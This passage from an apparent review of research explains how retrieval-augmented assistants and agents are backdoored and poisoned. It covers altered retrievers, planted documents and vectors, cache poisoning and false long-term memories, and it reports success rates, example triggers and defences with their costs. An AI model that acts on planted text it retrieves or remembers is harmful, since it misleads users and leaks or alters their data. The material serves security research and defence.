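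The researchers trained retrievers for three outcomes: suppressing useful evidence, keeping one chosen document in the results, and prolonging the search. The table gives answer quality as an F1 score, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the words of an answer match the reference answer. The middle column compares the altered retriever with the original on ordinary questions. The last two columns compare triggered questions with ordinary ones, both using the altered retriever.

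| Outcome | F1 change on ordinary questions | F1 fall when triggered | Effect on the search when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence suppressed | At most 1.92 points, up or down | 18.8 to 30.9 points | Irrelevant passages replace useful ones |
| One document kept in view | Falls of 0.3 to 2.4 points | 22.5 to 30.1 points | Document returned in every search for at least 99.8% of questions |
| Search prolonged (strongest version) | Falls of 1.0 and 2.6 points | 24.0 and 28.9 points | 78% to 88% more searches |

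To suppress evidence, the attacker trains the retriever to promote passages that the original retriever ranked near the bottom. Performance dropped more on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA, probably because HotpotQA questions require several documents, and missing any one of them can make the answer wrong.

Most of these tests inserted a trigger into the question, and the insertion itself could have confused the agent. A smaller test used 90 unmodified questions that already contained one of the triggers, an ordinary English word. On these questions, F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the altered retriever than with the original, so the retriever was responsible. The test also shows that users can set off the backdoor by accident. This would be hard to notice in an average score, because the word appears in only 0.8% of TriviaQA questions. The loss on those questions was about 15 points, which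 would lower the benchmark average by only about 0.1 points.

For the second outcome, the chosen document was the existing Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral. The article came first in more than 99.7% of triggered searches, even though the agent kept changing its queries. Some wrong answers came straight from the article. For example, when asked about the helicopter that carries the US president, the agent answered Leonardo da Vinci, whom the article mentions. The attacker can only choose among documents that already exist, so this outcome would be most useful to someone who benefits from a particular genuine document, such as a favourable product review. It was also less dormant than the first outcome in one respect, because the article appeared in the results for 1.8% to 2.7% of ordinary questions, although the original retriever never returned it.

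To prolong the search, the researchers trained a separate model on past searches to recognise passages that tend to come just before the agent stops. They then trained the retriever to favour other passages. On HotpotQA, the average number of searches rose from 2.2 to 4.0, and the agent's final accumulated text was 81% longer. Average completion time rose by 80% on HotpotQA and 126% on TriviaQA. Some of this increase probably comes from missing evidence alone, because the cathedral article also lengthened searches by about one round. At most six in 1,000 searches exceeded the agent's context limit, so the attack raises costs but rarely stops the service.

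These results depend on the agent's software sending the user's original question with every follow-up query, which keeps the trigger present in every search. In a system that sends only the new query, the trigger could disappear after the first search and the effect might be weaker.

Further training on clean data did not repair the retriever. Xu, Hua and Xiao trained it on 27,500 clean examples for up to 30 passes, but even at the best point, triggered answers scored 23 points below ordinary ones on TriviaQA and 30 points below on HotpotQA. They also found that the signals that standard backdoor detectors use can weaken while the malicious retrieval remains.

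### Vulnerable code from ten planted snippets

Programming assistants often search a database of existing code and use the results as examples. A backdoored retriever could supply examples with security flaws, and the model might copy those flaws into new software. Li, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), using a retriever based on CodeBERT, a model trained on code and text.

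The attacker publishes the altered retriever and gets ten vulnerable snippets into a database of about 22,000, for example by posting them on public sites from which the operator collects code. A common word in the programmer's request triggers the backdoor. Li and colleagues tested three such words, each found in 6% to 8% of requests. Ordinary programmers would therefore trigger the backdoor often, and much more often than if it required a secret phrase.

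At least one planted snippet reached the top five results for 37% to 51% of triggered requests, and the top ten for 51% to 66%. Whether the attacker knew what else was in the database made no consistent difference. When only one snippet was planted, it reached the top ten 19% of the time. On requests without the trigger word, the backdoored retriever ranked the correct code slightly higher than the clean one did.

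The models then received the top ten results. GPT-4o produced vulnerable code for 29% to 41% of triggered requests, compared with 18% without an attack. For DeepSeek-R1, the range was 24% to 42%, compared with 8%. Planted snippets cannot explain the whole increase, because an older attack, BadCode, got a snippet into the top ten for at most 4% of requests in the same test, yet DeepSeek-R1's rate of vulnerable code was still 18% to 23%. Across the two models, the new attack's rates were 4 to 21 percentage points higher than BadCode's, which is a smaller increase than over no attack but still serious for a tool that writes production software.

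The rates are also approximate because another language model classified the code as vulnerable or safe. On 100 programs that human reviewers also labeled, the model identified 71% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 23% of the safe ones. The study used only Python code and one type of retriever.

Li and colleagues tried three defences, and none reliably identified the planted snippets:

- Spectral signatures, which look for embeddings that lie unusually far from the rest in one direction, found none of them.
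- Activation clustering, which divides embeddings into groups and treats one as suspicious, flagged 55% to 75%. The study does not report how much harmless code it flagged too, so this rate alone does not show that the method is useful.
- KillBadCode, which looks for unusual tokens in code, removed 55% to 70%, but only by coincidence. It never identified the attacker's tokens, and it flagged exactly the same tokens in a database with no planted code.

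### How realistic a malicious supplier is

Training a good retriever is expensive, so developers commonly download one from a public site such as Hugging Face. An attacker could publish an altered copy of a well-known retriever and advertise it as an improvement. The published experiments suggest its scores on ordinary queries would support the claim. But none of these studies reports finding such a retriever in real use, and the attacker would still have to persuade operators to choose it over the original.

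The attacker also needs to know something about the victim's documents. Xu, Hua and Xiao's attacker trains the retriever on passages from the collection that the victim will search, which is easy for Wikipedia, scientific papers or public technical manuals. But an attacker who has never seen a company's internal files could not choose one to promote, and the experiments do not show how well evidence suppression would work on an unfamiliar collection.

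An operator who starts with a clean retriever can still introduce a backdoor by fine-tuning it on someone else's data, as in the attacks by Long and colleagues and by Clop and Teglia. The source of the training data therefore matters as much as the source of the model.

Operators who build their own index are partly protected. A supplier can't give them altered vectors or a database with planted text, which would stop *TrojanRAG* as long as they index only documents from trusted sources. They are less protected if they collect documents from the public, as in the code study, because those documents may include the planted snippets.

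The victim in *Backdoor in the Loop* builds its own index, but this gives no protection. It uses the supplier's retriever to compute every document vector and later every query vector, so the backdoor is present in both steps. Rebuilding the index with the same retriever would reproduce the same vectors. Even a trusted copy of the document encoder might not reveal the problem. Clop and Teglia trained only the query encoder, so every document would have the same vector as in a clean system, and the difference would appear only when a triggered query arrived. Comparing the rankings with those of a second, independent retriever could reveal this, but only if the test queries include the trigger.

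## Poisoned documents and vectors in the retrieval index

An attacker who cannot alter the retriever may still be able to add text to the collection it searches. Many assistants index web pages, wikis, support tickets or shared folders, so outsiders and junior employees can often add a document. The attack leaves the main model and the retriever unchanged and adds only a few entries to an index that may hold millions.

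### Two conditions for a planted document

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) names two conditions that a planted document must meet. It must rank among the top k results for the target question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model that reads it to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

Let $\theta_k(q)$ be the k-th highest score $s(q,d)$ among the genuine documents for question $q$. A single planted document $p$ meets the retrieval condition when

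$$s(q,p) > \theta_k(q)$$

Suppose the leave assistant reads the top three documents for the question about unused leave, and someone has planted a document that scores 0.76:

| Document | Cosine score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave policy | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| Planted document | 0.76 | | 2 |
| Holiday questions and answers | 0.74 | 2 | 3 |
| Guide for part-time staff | 0.69 | 3 | 4 (not read) |
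| Payroll calendar | 0.58 | 4 | 5 (not read) |

The planted document only has to score above 0.69, so it can rank below the real policy and still reach the model. It displaces the guide for part-time staff, which this employee needs because she works part time. The model therefore gains a false claim and loses useful evidence. It may still answer correctly because the leave policy is still retrieved, but three planted documents scoring above 0.82 would leave it with no genuine text.

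The two conditions can conflict. A document that only repeated the question would rank very high but contain no answer. An earlier attack produced meaningless text that the retriever returned for all sorts of questions, but Zou and colleagues found that this text did not steer the model to a chosen answer. They built each of their own texts from two parts, one for each condition.

In one test, an attacker planted five texts for each target question in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The attacker could not see the collection, the retriever's parameters or the language model. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the language model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. Five other attacks each succeeded on less than 70%.

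The main limitation is that the attacker has to choose each question in advance. The attack suits someone who wants to change the answer to one predictable question, but not someone who wants to influence the answers to whatever people ask about a company or a politician.

### Documents that only triggered questions reach

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BadRAG*, tied planted passages to a word or topic that can appear in many different questions. If $q \oplus \tau$ is a question that contains the trigger $\tau$, the attacker wants

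$$s(q \oplus \tau,\, p) > \theta_k(q \oplus \tau) \quad \text{and} \quad s(q,p) < \theta_k(q)$$

The second inequality makes the passage a backdoor because it keeps the passage out of the results when the trigger is absent. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, calls such planted documents test-time backdoors because the attacker changes no model parameters.

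The method resembles retriever training, but the attacker keeps the retriever's weights fixed and instead adjusts the passage until its embedding lies near those of questions containing the trigger and far from those of other questions. The attacker needs a copy of the retriever, which anyone can download if the operator uses a public one.

Xue and colleagues tested three retrievers on three collections. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top ten.

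| Retriever | Questions with the trigger | Questions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.1% to 100% | 0.12% to 0.54% |
| ANCE | 29.6% to 81.5% | 0.09% to 0.35% |
| DPR | 16.9% to 42.9% | 0.11% to 0.29% |

The passages stayed dormant with every retriever but worked reliably only with Contriever. DPR and ANCE were each trained on one of the three collections, and the attack on each was weakest on that collection. Training on relevant questions may therefore give some protection, although two cases are not much evidence.

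Ten planted passages, or 0.04% of the collection, were enough to change the answers of large commercial models. In one test, the passages exploited the models' caution to make them refuse. GPT-4 refused 74.6% of triggered questions from Natural Questions, compared with 0.01% of ordinary ones, and Claude 3 refused 99.5% of triggered questions. In another test, the attacker planted genuine but one-sided articles. GPT-4's share of negative answers rose from 0.2% to 72% for questions about a politician and from 3% to 79% for questions about a company. Checking the planted text for false statements would not have helped much, because the articles were factual.

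Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) needed only one planted document for their attack, *Phantom*. They compare it to backdoor poisoning of a classifier, except that it requires no tampering with training. Their triggers were names of brands and celebrities, which users mention without knowing they are triggers. In a collection of more than 8 million passages, the document missed the top five results for at most 10.7% of triggered questions. Four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters then expressed the attacker's biased opinion in 80% to 96% of cases, and never did so without the attack.

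Results for other goals were less clear. One model refused 67% of triggered questions after the attack, but it had already refused 57% of them before. In a test with an email tool, Llama 3 used the tool for 64% of triggered questions, although the user had not asked it to.

Each of these tests used only 25 questions, so a measured rate of 88% is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 97%. The main results also omit how often the document appeared for questions without the trigger, which makes the evidence of dormancy weaker than in *BadRAG*. Chaudhari and colleagues showed that the attack can work on a real product. They planted a document in NVIDIA's ChatRTX, which answers questions about files on a user's computer, without knowing which retriever it used. The retriever ranked the document first, and the model followed the document's instructions. They reported the attack to NVIDIA.

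An index can also deliver the trigger for a backdoor in another component. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* describes an attack called BALD, in which the attacker fine-tunes the main model to behave unsafely when a retrieved document contains the trigger, so the user's question doesn't need to contain it.

### Vectors close to almost every question

In the attacks above, the attacker plants text and the retriever computes its vector. Someone who can write to the vector database, or who supplies a ready-made index, can choose the vector too. The search does not check that a vector matches the text stored with it, so the attacker can pair any text with any vector.

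The most useful positions are those close to very many questions. A vector that appears among the nearest neighbours of an unusually large number of others is known as a hub. In spaces with many dimensions, the centre of a collection is a natural place for one. If document vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ vary independently around a centre $c$, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, their average squared distances are

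$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x_i - c\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma), \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$$

A typical document is therefore about 1.4 times as far from another document as it is from the centre. In two dimensions this matters little, because a large collection will contain some documents that lie very close together. With hundreds of dimensions, nearly all distances are close to the average, so the centre may be closer to a document than any other document is.

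*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an attack named Black-Hole. For normally distributed vectors, Li and colleagues proved that the centre is very likely to be a document's nearest neighbour if no single direction dominates the variation and, roughly,

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)} \gtrsim \log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

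The left side measures how many dimensions have substantial variation, $n$ is the number of documents, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. In simulations, the effect was almost absent with 10 dimensions and could become nearly certain with 1,000. Li and colleagues also found that almost no real document vectors lie near the centre, so a planted vector has little competition there.

Real collections cover many subjects, and a single centre is far from most of them. Vectors planted at that centre took about 30% of the places in the top ten. Li and colleagues therefore grouped similar documents and planted vectors at the centre of each group, adding 1% to the size of the collection. With exact search, these vectors took 30% to 77% of the top ten places, depending on the retriever and the collection, and at least one appeared for 46% to 94% of questions.

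Large systems usually use approximate search, which is faster because it does not compare the question with every vector. It gave no protection against planted vectors, which took 55% of the top ten places with exact search and between 53% and 57% with three approximate methods, averaged over three retrievers and three collections.

The attacker does not need access to the victim's database if the victim downloads a dataset with ready-made vectors. Li and colleagues planted vectors in three such public datasets and got similar results, with the planted vectors taking 71% to 76% of the top ten places. In another version, the attacker can insert vectors into the database but not read it, and works from public questions embedded with the same retriever. The inserted vectors took more than 30% of the top ten places in 10 of 14 collections. This attack did worst where questions and documents had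 very similar embeddings.

The Black-Hole attack is mostly untriggered disruption. It lowered a question-answering system's F1 score from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on a harder benchmark, so an operator would probably notice quickly. It also needs many more entries than *PoisonedRAG*, since 1% of a collection of 2.7 million documents is about 27,000 vectors. Vectors planted near a single subject would be closer to a backdoor, but the experiments spread them over the whole collection. The study is still relevant to backdoors because it shows that reading the text in an index is not enough to find planted vectors. The attacker can attach harmless-looking text to a planted vector, and an operator would have to recompute the embedding from that text to see the mismatch.

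### Search that visits only part of the index

HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) is a common approximate search method. It links each document vector to some of its neighbours in a graph with several layers. The top layer contains few vectors and the bottom layer contains all of them. A search starts at a fixed point near the top, moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the question, and goes down a layer when no neighbour is closer than the current vector. At the bottom, it keeps a list of promising candidates, explores their neighbours and returns the k closest vectors it found.

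The planted document in the leave example scored 0.76, which would guarantee it a place in the results of an exact search. In a graph search, it also needs to be on a path that the search follows. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) measured this effect in *Poisoning the Neighborhood*. With 500,000 documents, an exact search took 70.5 milliseconds and a graph search took 0.7, so operators have a strong reason to use graph search. Graph search retrieved the documents planted by Topic-FlipRAG, an earlier attack that targets questions on a chosen topic, less often than exact search did. For the questions that the attacker had used to prepare the documents, the difference was 8.6 percentage points with 500,000 documents and 17.4 points with a million.

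New questions and larger collections weakened the attacks much more. When users asked different questions on the same topic, *PoisonedRAG* got a planted document into the top five for 90.8% of them in a collection of 10,000 documents, but for only 9.6% in a collection of 100,000. *Topic-FlipRAG*'s rate fell from 93.7% with 10,000 documents to 9.2% with 500,000. A larger collection has more genuine documents that match each question well, so a planted one needs a higher score to reach the top five. *PoisonedRAG* still reached the top five for every question it had targeted, so these results show a limit on which other questions it affects and do not contradict its original success rate.

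Chen and colleagues then designed an attack for graph search. The attacker can only publish text and knows that the system uses HNSW, but does not know the retriever or the users' questions. Most of the planted documents each address a different kind of question on the topic. A few others cover what those documents have in common, so that the indexing software tends to link the whole set. A search that reaches one planted document can easily reach the rest. All the documents recommend the same product or service for the same reason.

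With 40 or 60 planted documents among 2 million from Wikipedia, at least one planted document appeared in the top five search results for 72% to 74% of new questions. The rate for the earlier attacks was 0.4% to 6.0% in the same test. The final answer contained the attacker's recommendation for 26% to 31% of questions, so the model often received a planted document without repeating its recommendation. On a smaller set of real user questions, the recommendation appeared in 24% to 26% of answers.

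Only part of this improvement comes from the graph. When the search kept 16 candidates, adding the linking documents raised the retrieval rate from 56.3% to 65.9%. With exact search, these documents added only 0.7 points, so nearly all of that gain came from the graph. But with 256 candidates, the graph contributed less than one point. Most of the attack's advantage therefore comes from covering many kinds of question. A wider search would not stop the attack, because it finds slightly more planted documents overall.

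Any user can trigger this attack by asking for advice on a chosen topic. In this it resembles the backdoors in *BadRAG* and *Phantom*, but the main experiments used only questions on the chosen topics, so they do not show how the system behaved on other topics.

### Stored answers to similar questions

Some services keep a semantic cache, an index of past questions with their answers. When a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the service returns the old answer without running the model. This can save a lot of money when many people ask about the same thing. Unlike a KV cache, a semantic cache stores finished text and matches questions by meaning.

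A semantic cache makes the attacker's task easier in one respect because it sends a stored answer straight to the user, whereas a model may ignore a planted document. The attacker only has to get the answer they want stored with a question similar to the target question.

Wu, Wang and colleagues showed in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (February 2026) that an ordinary user can poison the cache of a language model service. The attacker sends a question that resembles the target question but leads the model to produce the attacker's answer. The service stores the question and answer, then returns that answer to the next person who asks something similar. The attacker knew nothing about the embedding models or similarity thresholds. In 500 attempts for each configuration, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on Amazon's cloud, 87% on Alibaba's and 89% on Microsoft's.

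In GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, 95.7% of reworded questions also received the planted answer when the attacker had no inside knowledge. The rate fell to 70.0% when the attacker tailored the attack to the cache's own models, because the stored question then matched the exact target question more closely than reworded versions of it.

The poisoned entry fits the definition of a backdoor while it lasts, because it affects only questions close to one the attacker chose. But it may not last long. Alibaba's cache deletes entries after 10 seconds by default, and Wu and colleagues used the same setting for the other two clouds, which have no default. The attacker would have to keep sending the question to maintain the effect. The attack is also less reliable when the cache already contains similar questions, because a genuine entry may match better. The researchers filled the cache with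 randomly chosen questions, so such competition was probably rarer than it would be for a popular topic.

Existing defences performed poorly because they examine each incoming question alone, and the attacker's question can look harmless. Their average F1 scores for detecting an attack were between 0.37 and 0.53, where 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues propose checking the stored answer against the new user's question. A language model calculates how surprising the answer would be as a reply to that question, and the service rejects answers that are too surprising. This method scored between 0.80 and 0.92.

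The new defence works best on factual questions, where a mismatch is obvious, as when someone asks for the highest mountain and the cache returns a text about a different one. A recommendation for an obscure brand is harder to detect because it looks like a normal reply to a question about the best headset. The F1 scores also come from a test on 100 questions. In a real cache, where few entries are malicious, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

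Giving each user a separate cache would stop one user from attacking another, but it would also remove most of the cache's benefit, because one person seldom asks the same thing twice. Raising the similarity threshold also limits reuse. In GPTCache, the attack remained effective until the threshold passed 0.95, far above the default of 0.8, and at that level the cache could reuse few answers.

### Defences and their costs

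Research on protecting the index itself is scarce. Of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only four focus on the integrity of the stored collection. Most of the other defences act later, filtering the search results or changing how the model uses them. Only two of the 56 papers mainly address attacks on questions that the attacker cannot predict, although 31 of the 64 attack papers study such attacks.

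RobustRAG, a method described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), offers the strongest guarantee. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. A planted passage can influence only the answer from its own group. In a simple version with five passages, one per group, four clean answers that agreed would outvote the one corrupted by a planted passage. This holds whatever the planted passage contains, so the method can offer a guarantee that a filter cannot.

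RobustRAG's guarantee holds only while the number of planted passages stays below a limit. *Phantom* plants one document, which could fall within that limit. The attack by Chen and colleagues would often exceed it, because planted documents filled all five places for 35% of questions in a collection of 500,000, leaving no clean answers to combine. Correct answers also vary in wording, so RobustRAG needs special methods to combine them. Chaudhari and colleagues expect the approach to add processing and probably to make answers less useful. This loss seems especially likely for questions that require facts from several documents, since the model may never see those documents together.

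TrustRAG filters results instead. For each question, it divides the retrieved documents into two clusters and treats the denser one as malicious, on the assumption that planted documents resemble each other. Li and colleagues tested it against their Black-Hole attack, and it flagged 58% to 74% of the planted vectors. But so many planted vectors had reached the top ten that only one to three genuine documents remained after filtering. The planted vectors also stayed in the database, so they could appear in the results for later questions.

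Li et al. and Chen et al. tested several other defences in 2026. Recall in the table measures how well the search still finds the genuine results it should return.

| Defence | Tested by | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting and rescaling all vectors to reduce hubs | Li and colleagues | Planted share of the top ten falls from 53%–77% to 2%–12% | Recall falls to 59%–77% |
| Deleting vectors that sample searches return too often | Li and colleagues | Share falls from 53%–77% to 2%–7%, but can stay as high as 92% if the attacker worked from public questions | Recall of 95%–96%; takes seconds with approximate search |
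| RAGDefender, which clusters the results | Chen and colleagues | Removes 21%–24% of planted documents when the top five contains one | Also removes 61%–63% of genuine documents |
| Removing text that a language model finds surprising | Chen and colleagues | Removes half of 40 planted documents | Also removes 26% of the collection, about 512,000 documents |
| Rewriting the question before the search | Chen and colleagues | Attack success stays at 34.5% | Extra processing for each question |
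| Reordering the top 50 results with a second model | Chen and colleagues | Attack success falls by 3 to 5 points | A second model scores 50 documents per question |

Deleting over-retrieved vectors seems to offer the best trade-off, because it is quick and removes few genuine documents, but it would not have found the documents planted by Chen and colleagues. They tested two similar checks, one for documents that are near neighbours of unusually many others and one for documents with unusually many links in the graph. Neither detected any of the planted documents. When the top five results contained no planted documents, RAGDefender still removed more than 79% of the genuine ones, so an operator would lose genuine documents on every ordinary question.

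Xue and colleagues suggest another way to detect a backdoor that depends on a particular word, which is to hide each word of the question in turn and check whether the top document's score drops sharply. This distinguished triggered from ordinary questions when the trigger was a single token, but two-token triggers required hiding two tokens at once. The operator does not know the trigger's length, and hiding longer stretches also changes the scores of ordinary questions, which makes them harder to tell apart from triggered ones.

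Operators can also restrict who may add documents to the index and accept only documents from verified sources, which does not require them to recognise a malicious document. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that verifying sources would need digital signatures and an authority to issue the keys, and it is unclear who would run such an authority for documents from the open web. Strict rules would also exclude much of the fresh public information that makes retrieval useful. They are more practical for a company's internal policies, because the operator already knows who should be writing those documents.

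## Long-term memory of assistants and agents

An assistant writes the notes in its long-term memory itself, whereas a retrieval index holds documents that other people wrote. A false note can therefore keep influencing answers weeks after the text that caused it has left the assistant's context.

### The life of a memory record

Suppose an employee asks her assistant to summarise a travel company's web page. The page contains text aimed at the assistant, which then writes a memory that she always books through this company. Some assistants write memories by calling a software tool. In others, a separate program called a memory manager processes the conversation afterwards and selects what to keep.

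Storing the record can make it more influential. According to Lin and colleagues, software may distil stored entries into a general lesson, which can rank higher in later searches and look more authoritative. They also cite an experiment in which claims were sometimes stored in more confident wording than the user had used. The record may also no longer name the web page it came from, much as an agent's summary can omit a rule.

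Three weeks later, the employee asks the assistant for help with a trip to Lisbon. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an assistant can retrieve memories. It can search for those whose embeddings are closest to the request, have a second model choose the relevant ones, or put every stored memory in the prompt. With the third method, the false record is always in the prompt, and only the assistant's own judgement of relevance keeps it from affecting unrelated answers.

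The assistant now recommends the company or, if it is an agent, makes the booking. Other agents that share the memory can read the record too. The employee can delete the record once she notices it, but by then the assistant may have written new records based on it. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned new procedures from harmful old ones. Deleting the old procedures recovered little of the lost performance. Also deleting everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

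During those three weeks, the employee may have asked about spreadsheets and meetings without seeing any sign of the record. The record works like a backdoor triggered by the topic of travel, which the attacker selected by deciding what the record was about. A record that made the assistant praise the company in every answer would have no such trigger, and the employee would probably notice it the same day.

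Researchers at the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated attack runs on agents with memory. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* reports that some attacks were hard to tell from normal behaviour until late in the interaction. Checks of individual steps could miss them, so an auditor needs logs that connect the original memory write to the later action.

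### From database access to ordinary questions

AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, assumes that the attacker can write directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base and that the user's question contains a special trigger. Lin and colleagues report that it succeeded more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the records poisoned. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, object that an attacker often can neither write to the memory or knowledge base directly nor control what other users type.

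The MINJA attack needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. The agent stores past questions with the reasoning it used to answer them, and retrieves similar ones as worked examples. In a hospital, for example, the attacker asks about patient A and falsely claims that A's data is now filed under patient B. The agent reasons accordingly, looks up B and stores the exchange. The attacker repeats this, shortening the false claim each time, until the stored question looks ordinary but the stored reasoning still substitutes B for A. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the mention of A acts as the trigger, and the agent follows the stored example and returns B's records.

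Across three types of agent, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the false reasoning that the attacker wanted stored, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim led the agent to repeat it. Dong and colleagues measured the second rate on all later questions, whether or not every injection had worked, so it already accounts for failed injections. This rate averaged from 57% for one set of hospital records to 99% for a shopping agent. On questions that did not mention the victim, performance fell by less than two percentage points for the hospital and shopping agents, but by ten points on a general knowledge test.

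Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, asked how well MINJA would work on a health-record agent already in use. They first attacked an agent with an empty memory, then one with six genuine records.

| Genuine records in memory | Records retrieved per question | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
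| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The attacker asked four questions instead of two in the last two rows, but this change alone made no significant difference. The outcome depended on whether the agent retrieved the false records. Two of the six genuine records concerned the victim, and they resembled an ordinary question about that patient more closely than the false records did, because the false records also mentioned another patient's number. When the agent retrieved more records, they again included the false ones.

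Dong and colleagues mixed the attacker's questions with those of other users, but none of the other users asked about the victim, so the attack faced little of the competition that matters most. A fuller memory still had some effect. When the number of other users' questions rose from 25 to 100, success on one set of hospital records fell from 69% to 31%, although it stayed above 80% on two other datasets.

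The newer study is also narrow. Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients, one test question, two small models and at most four attack questions per attempt, whereas MINJA normally used 10 or 15. Their agent judged similarity by counting the letters that differ between two questions, while the original experiments mainly compared embeddings. The results show that MINJA's success rate depends heavily on what is already in the memory. They do not establish a typical rate for real hospitals, where a long-standing patient would have many genuine records that the agent could retrieve instead of the false ones, and a newly admitted patient might have none.

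*Zombie Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which malicious web pages lead an agent to store instructions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) makes a similar criticism of this paper, saying that the attack works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, and that a memory system that removes duplicates would therefore stop it.

### A single planted record

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the attack to one interaction. The attacker cannot see or edit the memory, but has full access to the weights of the agent's model. The planted record has two parts. One contains many terms from a chosen topic, such as health, so that later questions on that topic retrieve the record. The other is a short optimised text that makes the model give a fixed answer, wherever the record appears in a long prompt.

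On MemoryOS, a research memory system, 46.5% of questions on the topic retrieved the record. When they did, the model gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time. The second rate leaves out every question that failed to retrieve the record, so the chance that a question on the topic gets the attacker's answer is the product:

$$0.465 \times 0.766 = 0.356$$

On MemGPT, another memory system, the same calculation gives 0.372 × 0.486, or 18.1%.

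The retrieval rate also falls over time, because newer records on the topic can be retrieved instead of the planted one. It was 61% for the first question on the topic after the attack, but averaged 43% over the first ten and 35% over the first fifty. The 46.5% is the average of these three rates.

Whether the optimised text works also depends on the model. Text prepared on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters never worked on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions, but it worked 76% of the time on a fine-tuned copy of the original. Text prepared on two smaller models together worked on the 14-billion version 64% of the time. Tian and colleagues designed the attack for systems that store conversations word for word. Rewriting conversations before storing them would probably damage the optimised text, and they leave that case to future research.

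### Sleeper memory poisoning

Pulipaka and colleagues published an attack in May 2026 in which the attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant. The attacker has no account on the service and no access to the model or the memory. The document leads the assistant to store a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a brand or a rule about where to upload files. The researchers developed one version of the attack that can be reused across many documents and goals. They also reworded the false memories to resemble questions that the user might later ask.

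They tested six recent models with 700 combinations of document and goal. In 500, the goal was to change what the assistant said or believed about the user, and in the other 200 it was to change what an agent did. For the later stages, they placed false memories among harmless ones and started new sessions without the document. Half of these sessions were on a topic related to the false memory.

The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six models. The assistants wrote their own memories, and a second model chose which ones to retrieve.

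| Stage | Answers, related topic | Answers, unrelated topic | Agent actions, related topic | Agent actions, unrelated topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant writes the false memory | 64.2%–99.8% | same | 6.5%–97.0% | same |
| Written memory is among those retrieved | 90%–95% | 3%–8% | 94%–98% | 13%–18% |
| Retrieved memory changes behaviour | 42%–85% | 0%–6% | 60%–89% | 6%–17% |
| Whole attack | 41.0%–73.9% | 0%–1.0% | 3.0%–66.0% | 0%–5.0% |

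The most striking numbers are the 99.8% for writing, 94% to 98% for retrieval and 60% to 89% for use. (The paper's introduction calls the last of these a retrieval rate, but the results show that it is the rate of use.) Each stage depends on the one before, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

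Multiplying the highest rates gives 0.998 × 0.98 × 0.89, or 87%, but no model came close to this. The 99.8% is GPT-5.5's rate for goals about answers, while the 98% is GPT-5.4's rate for agent actions and the 89% is Gemini 3.1 Pro's, also for agent actions.

The calculation needs rates for the same model and the same kind of goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 6.5% of the memories about agent actions and acted on 60% of those retrieved, so the estimate for the whole attack is 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or 3.7%. The product is approximate because writing was tested separately from the later stages. For GPT-5.4 and agent actions, the product is 79%, yet the highest rate for the whole attack on any model was 66.0%.

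These rates apply to one later session, while a stored record can affect many. If $w$ is the chance of writing the record, $r$ the chance of retrieving it and $u$ the chance of using it, the chance of at least one success in $n$ related sessions is

$$w\,\big(1-(1-ru)^n\big)$$

provided that the sessions are independent. For GPT-5.5 and agent actions, this rises from 69% after one session to 90% after three. For Sonnet 4.6 it can never exceed 6.5%, however many sessions follow. Real sessions are not fully independent, but a false record that the assistant never writes cannot do harm later, which makes writing a good place to intervene.

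The whole attack changed at most 1% of answers when the topic was unrelated, compared with 41% to 74% when it was related, so these records stayed dormant much like backdoors. They were less dormant in agents, where up to 5% of unrelated tasks went wrong. Each of these groups contained only 100 sessions, so small differences between models mean little.

The software around a model also affects how easily it writes false memories. GPT-5.5 wrote fewer when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's software does. Sonnet 4.6 still resisted most false memories about agent actions in more permissive set-ups, which suggests that its training helped too.

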